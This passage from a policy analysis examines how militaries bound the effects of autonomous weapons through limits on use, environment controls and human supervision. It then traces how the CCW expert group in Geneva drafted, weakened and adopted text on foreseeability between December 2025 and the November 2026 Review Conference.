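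Boulanin and colleagues attribute both shootings to what engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who has only been monitoring a system cannot grasp the situation fast enough when something goes wrong. They quote a Patriot commander who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Two shootings cannot establish a failure rate for other weapons, and the sky a Patriot crew watches is much clearer than the streets the user of a loitering weapon has to watch. Better identification equipment might also have saved the Tornado. But the case is strong evidence against treating a person's approval as proof of control, because the British inquiry describes a crew who had the final decision and made the same mistake as the software.

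### Bounding the effects instead

A military can also accept that it will not fully predict a weapon's behaviour, and limit the harm the weapon could do if it acts unexpectedly. The user assumes that the recogniser will mistake a bus for a tank, and checks whether any buses are within reach. Militaries have long used autonomous weapons this way. Boulanin and colleagues group the methods into controls on the weapon's parameters of use, controls on its environment, and human supervision.

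Parameters of use include the type of target, the area and duration of the search, the number and power of the munitions, and fail-safe mechanisms that make the weapon shut down or return if it leaves its permitted area. They mainly reduce the user's uncertainty about where and when a strike will happen, but they also reduce the number of objects the recognition software could misidentify. If the loitering weapon searches a small area and passes over 50 civilian vehicles instead of 2,000, its chance of a false match falls from 86% to about 5%, even though the software is unchanged. If it carries one small warhead, it can carry out only one mistaken strike, and the user knows roughly how large the blast will be.

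The ICRC suggests limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, which remain military however they are used. An ordinary lorry becomes a target only through its use, which sensors cannot reliably detect. Even with tanks the control is imperfect, because the crew may be surrendering or civilians may be standing beside them. Programmers can add a no-strike list of schools and hospitals, but it will omit any that are not mapped, such as a clinic that recently opened in a basement. Area limits depend on the weapon's navigation, so an opponent who feeds it false satellite signals might lead it across the boundary.

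**Controls on the environment** keep civilians and friendly forces away from the weapon. Militaries declare exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and use fences and warnings on land. These measures reduce uncertainty about what else might trigger a strike, regardless of how the weapon recognises targets. If there are no civilian vehicles in the area, it doesn't matter which ones the weapon would confuse with tanks.

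An exclusion zone is hard to keep empty. A navy can watch a stretch of open sea for ten minutes, but nobody can fence off a contested town, and people fleeing the fighting may not know where the boundary is. Fences and warning signs did not protect civilians adequately from anti-personnel mines. Users must still make the legal judgements about each attack, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering inside the zone remain protected from attack.

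**Human supervision** deals with changes after launch. A supervisor who sees children walk into the street can call off the strike. In principle, this makes supervision the most flexible control, because it can work even when nobody foresaw the problem.

Human supervision requires time, attention and a working connection. A ship facing a volley of missiles may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to assess each missile. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings must then make up for weak supervision. Such limits are feasible for the ship's gun.

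A supervisor's attention is harder to guarantee. People monitor a system less carefully the more reliable they believe it to be, so good test results can make supervision worse. A trusting supervisor is especially likely to miss rare failures that look plausible. If a weapon fails in 1% of engagements and its supervisor misses one failure in ten, multiplying the two gives a wrongful strike in 0.1% of engagements, but this calculation assumes the supervisor is equally alert to every failure. Too little trust is also dangerous. Boulanin and colleagues cite Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, as a case of operators relying too little on their system.

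Proper supervision also takes many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the roboticists Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that requires one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. A dozen loitering weapons with one payload each would need 25 people. Militaries want autonomy partly to avoid needing so many people. CSIS reports that a single small drone strike in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, and calls software "the only way out" of this staffing demand.

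Jamming is perhaps the most serious problem for supervision, because it is also a main reason for wanting autonomous weapons. CSIS describes the link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's drones, most of which crash or drift off course when electronic warfare cuts it. A drone that can find and strike targets by itself would keep working when jammed, but nobody could call it back. CSIS considers Russia's V2U the closest yet to such a drone. Designers can make a weapon abort when it loses contact, which is safer but gives up the advantage that justified building it. A treaty or military policy that relies mainly on supervision would therefore be weakest in the conditions where armies have most reason to use these weapons.

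Requiring an operator to approve each strike does not necessarily solve this either. Boulanin and colleagues regard a weapon whose operator merely rubber-stamps its choices as an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough when AI recommends targets and leaves people less time to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

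Because each control fails in different circumstances, Boulanin and colleagues expect that users will need all three in most situations, and that when one is unavailable the others must be stricter. They accept that weapons aimed at objects might sometimes operate without supervision, if limits on the weapon and its surroundings make it certain enough that no protected people or objects are at risk. A loitering weapon that searches for tanks for 20 minutes over an empty training area in enemy territory might qualify. If the same weapon were used over a town while the enemy jammed its link, the user could not clear the streets or supervise it, and would have to rely on the target profile and a small search area. Those limits seem unlikely to be enough if nobody can list the errors its recogniser might make.

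## What states have agreed and disputed in Geneva

Limits on autonomous weapons bind an army only if its government adopts them or the law requires them. In Geneva, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has tried for years to agree on a text setting such limits. The group decides by consensus, so any of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can block any sentence in the text.

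In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for using them, and that developers should assess risks during design and testing. None requires a weapon's effects to be foreseeable. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) did not add such a rule.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* summarises the report as saying that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, train operators, and not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. But a state could set a time limit and a search area and still have little idea what the weapon would hit within those limits.

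Later in 2023 the CCW's parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed governments that wanted a treaty to work on the same document as those that opposed one. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024. He issued full versions in November 2024 and May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. He issued two more in December 2025 and June 2026, according to the document list of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

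### The December 2025 draft

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The group had agreed on this wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part of the text was final until the whole text was.

Other clauses described what states should do to keep effects foreseeable. Under one, the people responsible for using a weapon should be able to **adequately anticipate** and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area, and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out by itself. For example, the user of the loitering weapon might restrict it to one valley, 20 minutes and a single strike. The draft did not define "adequately".

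One clause said that states should ensure a system cannot significantly modify its **mission parameters** without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Under this clause, the loitering weapon could not extend its search into the next valley on its own after finding nothing in the first. It is less clear whether the clause would stop the weapon from gradually changing how it recognises tanks, since its instruction to attack them would stay the same. The clause would not affect a recogniser that developers froze before launch, however opaque it was.

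Under the draft's testing clause, states should use testing, evaluation and training to make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The testing and evaluation should include realistic simulations of operational use. The draft set no minimum number of trials or acceptable failure rate. Under a separate clause, a weapon should be reviewed again when a modification significantly affects how it selects or engages targets, which would probably cover some retraining of a recogniser.

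### Compared with the Red Cross test

The ICRC's three requirements in 2021 were prediction, understanding and explanation. The December ban kept only prediction and added the ability to limit the effects. Understanding appeared in the testing clause, but only as something states "should" ensure, and explanation did not appear at all.

Under the December wording, a user could launch the loitering weapon even though its recogniser is opaque, if trials gave enough grounds to anticipate the weapon's effects and the user could limit them. But a state could meet this test and still be unable to find out afterwards why its weapon had struck a school bus, or whether it would do so again.

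The ban ends with the words "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use", which replaced the ICRC's "sufficiently" with a legal standard. Users must foresee enough to apply IHL's rules to the attack they are planning, so the standard varies with the setting. But governments that disagree about how much foresight IHL requires would have the same disagreement about this clause.

Part of the wording already appears in Additional Protocol I, which treats an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a means of combat whose effects "cannot be limited as required" by the protocol. That rule does not include the word "anticipated". The ICRC would reply that nobody can limit effects they cannot foresee, which seems right, but a government that reads the law narrowly could still call the word an addition. Some governments in the talks, including Türkiye's, have not joined the protocol.

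### The last week of talks

The draft final report that the chair circulated on 7 July 2026 kept the ban. It also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, four terms absent from the December version. But it dropped a restriction on targets. The ICRC objected that earlier versions had confined autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

The group's final session opened on 31 August. The chair told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. By early that week he had revised the clause on predictability. A United Nations transcript records him removing the word "adequate" as ambiguous and extending the requirement from a weapon's operation to its effects, which strengthened the clause, at least as written.

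Australia was ready to accept the text but wanted "realistic" restored before "simulations". In another United Nations transcript, it also pointed out that terms such as "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings. Some of the resistance may therefore have been to the vocabulary, since a clause that lists both words without defining them leaves engineers unsure what to test.

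On Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in it, which sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He kept the disputed terms on predictability and added clarifications, but acknowledged that some delegations did not regard those terms as agreed under IHL. In the United Nations transcript for that day, he described the main changes without mentioning the ban on unforeseeable effects, so it was probably still in the draft.

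Several delegations said they could accept this version. Switzerland described it as the minimum needed to move forward and warned against further deletions. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss of the paragraph on manufacturing. Russia wanted more "fine-tuning". The United States said its main remaining concern was that the text should state existing legal principles correctly and make clear which of its provisions were not law.

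The chair sent the paragraphs on human control to an informal session that evening. On Friday he suspended the formal meeting, proposed to "stop the clock", and asked delegates to return at 7.30 pm to finish. They adopted the report by consensus that night.

### What survived

The following week, diplomats discussed the result at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference. Their statements, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, show that most of the December provisions on foreseeability had been removed or weakened.

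| Provision | December 2025 draft | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Deleted |
| Users can adequately anticipate and control effects | Included as a "should" | Fate of the specific clause unclear; a general requirement that people can understand anticipated effects remains |
| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Included as a "should" | Deleted |
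| Testing and evaluation | Included, with realistic simulations | Weakened; technical details missing |
| Review after significant modifications | Included as a "should" | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent; in the draft by July 2026 | Deleted |

The ICRC told the meeting that a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons had found "broad support" during the talks but was not in the final text. Brazil likewise regretted that the report did not recognise a prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Brazil sees this prohibition as following from existing IHL, so in its view the group had failed to restate the law as well as to extend it.

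Norway and France both listed the limits on changing mission parameters among the missing provisions. That clause may have been removed only in the last few hours. In a statement shortly before the Friday evening session, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters, but it had prepared the statement in advance and may have been working from an earlier draft.

France also said that the technical characteristics of tests and the review of modified systems needed more work. Ireland regretted that the rolling text no longer included such reviews or the references to predictability, reliability and traceability. Cuba added explainability to the list. Brazil said that every earlier version of the text had included the words on reliability, predictability and traceability, which is not quite right, since the December version lacked them.

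The clause on adequate anticipation is the hardest to trace. The chair told the meeting that the report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood" in different circumstances. This keeps part of the idea, but it is looser than requiring that the people launching a weapon can anticipate and control its effects. It is also unclear from the statements whether the December limits on duration, area and number of engagements were kept in full.

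The report does not make an unforeseeable attack lawful. It affirms that IHL applies, and Panama insisted that nobody could read it as weakening the existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. But the treaty's supporters lost a shared statement that those prohibitions require foresight. A government that thinks the law demands less can now point out that the group considered such a statement and left it out.

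The states agreed on which weapons they were discussing, after years of failing to do so. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair understood this working characterisation to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a category, such as a loitering weapon told to find military vehicles. It appears to exclude a weapon sent against a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation.

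### Who asked for the deletions

Austria told the preparatory meeting that the group had deleted important paragraphs and made changes, some of them fundamental, in response to last-minute proposals from "a few delegations", which it did not name. Norway said, more gently, that some measures "did not reach sufficient maturity in time". Both accounts may be true, because a government that opposes a clause can say that it needs more work.

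The governments' stated positions hint at who wanted the deletions. The United States told the meeting that the group had needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when states should review modified systems. Provisions on both subjects had been deleted from the text. Russia opposes new restrictions in general. But the group did much of its final bargaining in informal sessions, and the public statements do not show who asked for the ban's removal or whether the same governments wanted all the deletions.

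### For and against new rules

Russia argues that existing law is enough. It told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence, that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. Under that approach, each state would also decide how much its commanders need to foresee.

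The United States has also opposed a new binding treaty, arguing that existing law is sufficient, but it is more flexible than Russia about further work. It asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings, and expert subgroups on legal and technical questions, and it wants states to voluntarily share information about how they apply the law. This could help with unpredictability if governments described their test results, but no government would have to, and militaries have good reasons to hide their weapons' failures.

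Türkiye recorded its reservations before it joined the consensus. It understands the report to create no new obligations, and the word "must" to refer only to duties each state already has. It also holds that control and human judgement do not mean constant direct control, and that a system may act autonomously within parameters a person authorised beforehand. Türkiye rejected any duty to share source code or training data, and said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Because some governments read the consensus report this way, it can do little to settle what the law requires.

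China welcomed the report, supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW, and asked for a new mandate acceptable to everyone. India wanted time for more structured discussion and warned against stigmatising emerging technologies.

Singapore's delegate made perhaps the best case for patience, saying that many people would consider a binding treaty the "gold standard", but that one without the states most able to build and use these weapons would hardly be effective. This problem is especially serious for a ban on unpredictable weapons, because outsiders cannot judge a weapon's predictability by looking at it. They would need the developer's test results, so such a ban depends heavily on the cooperation of the states that have the weapons.

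Austria replied that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the questions left over from the final week, and that different national interpretations could undermine the law in the meantime. Norway argued that states could settle the missing provisions during treaty negotiations, with technical experts joining where necessary, and that non-binding guidelines could accompany a treaty. This combination would suit the problem of unpredictability quite well, because a treaty could ban attacks with unforeseeable effects while guidelines, which are easier to update, covered trials and retraining.

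Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In March 2026, it asked the group to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to the section on testing and review (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The phrase implied that the measures in that section were not themselves legal obligations, and the campaign wanted them to become legal rules.

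Support for negotiations has grown. Brazil made its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 42 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan. A year later, more than 70 states accepted the group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also described the September report as a sufficient foundation, although the report did not fully reflect the progress in the talks.

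In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapon systems by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. That vote could not produce a CCW protocol, and many governments would rather keep the talks in the CCW because the major military powers take part in it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Halfway through, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The parties still could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

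States gave the GGE two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Drafting will continue until 2028, and the group is to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The new mandate requires the group to draft an instrument, while the old one, which Brazil and Ireland had ruled out renewing, covered only the elements of an instrument. It is still much less than the treaty negotiations the two countries wanted. For the ban on unforeseeable effects, the consensus rule matters at least as much as the new mandate. Until September 2026 the ban was in the draft, and its supporters had to stop other governments from removing it. If the group starts from the September report, supporters will have to persuade every government to put the ban back.
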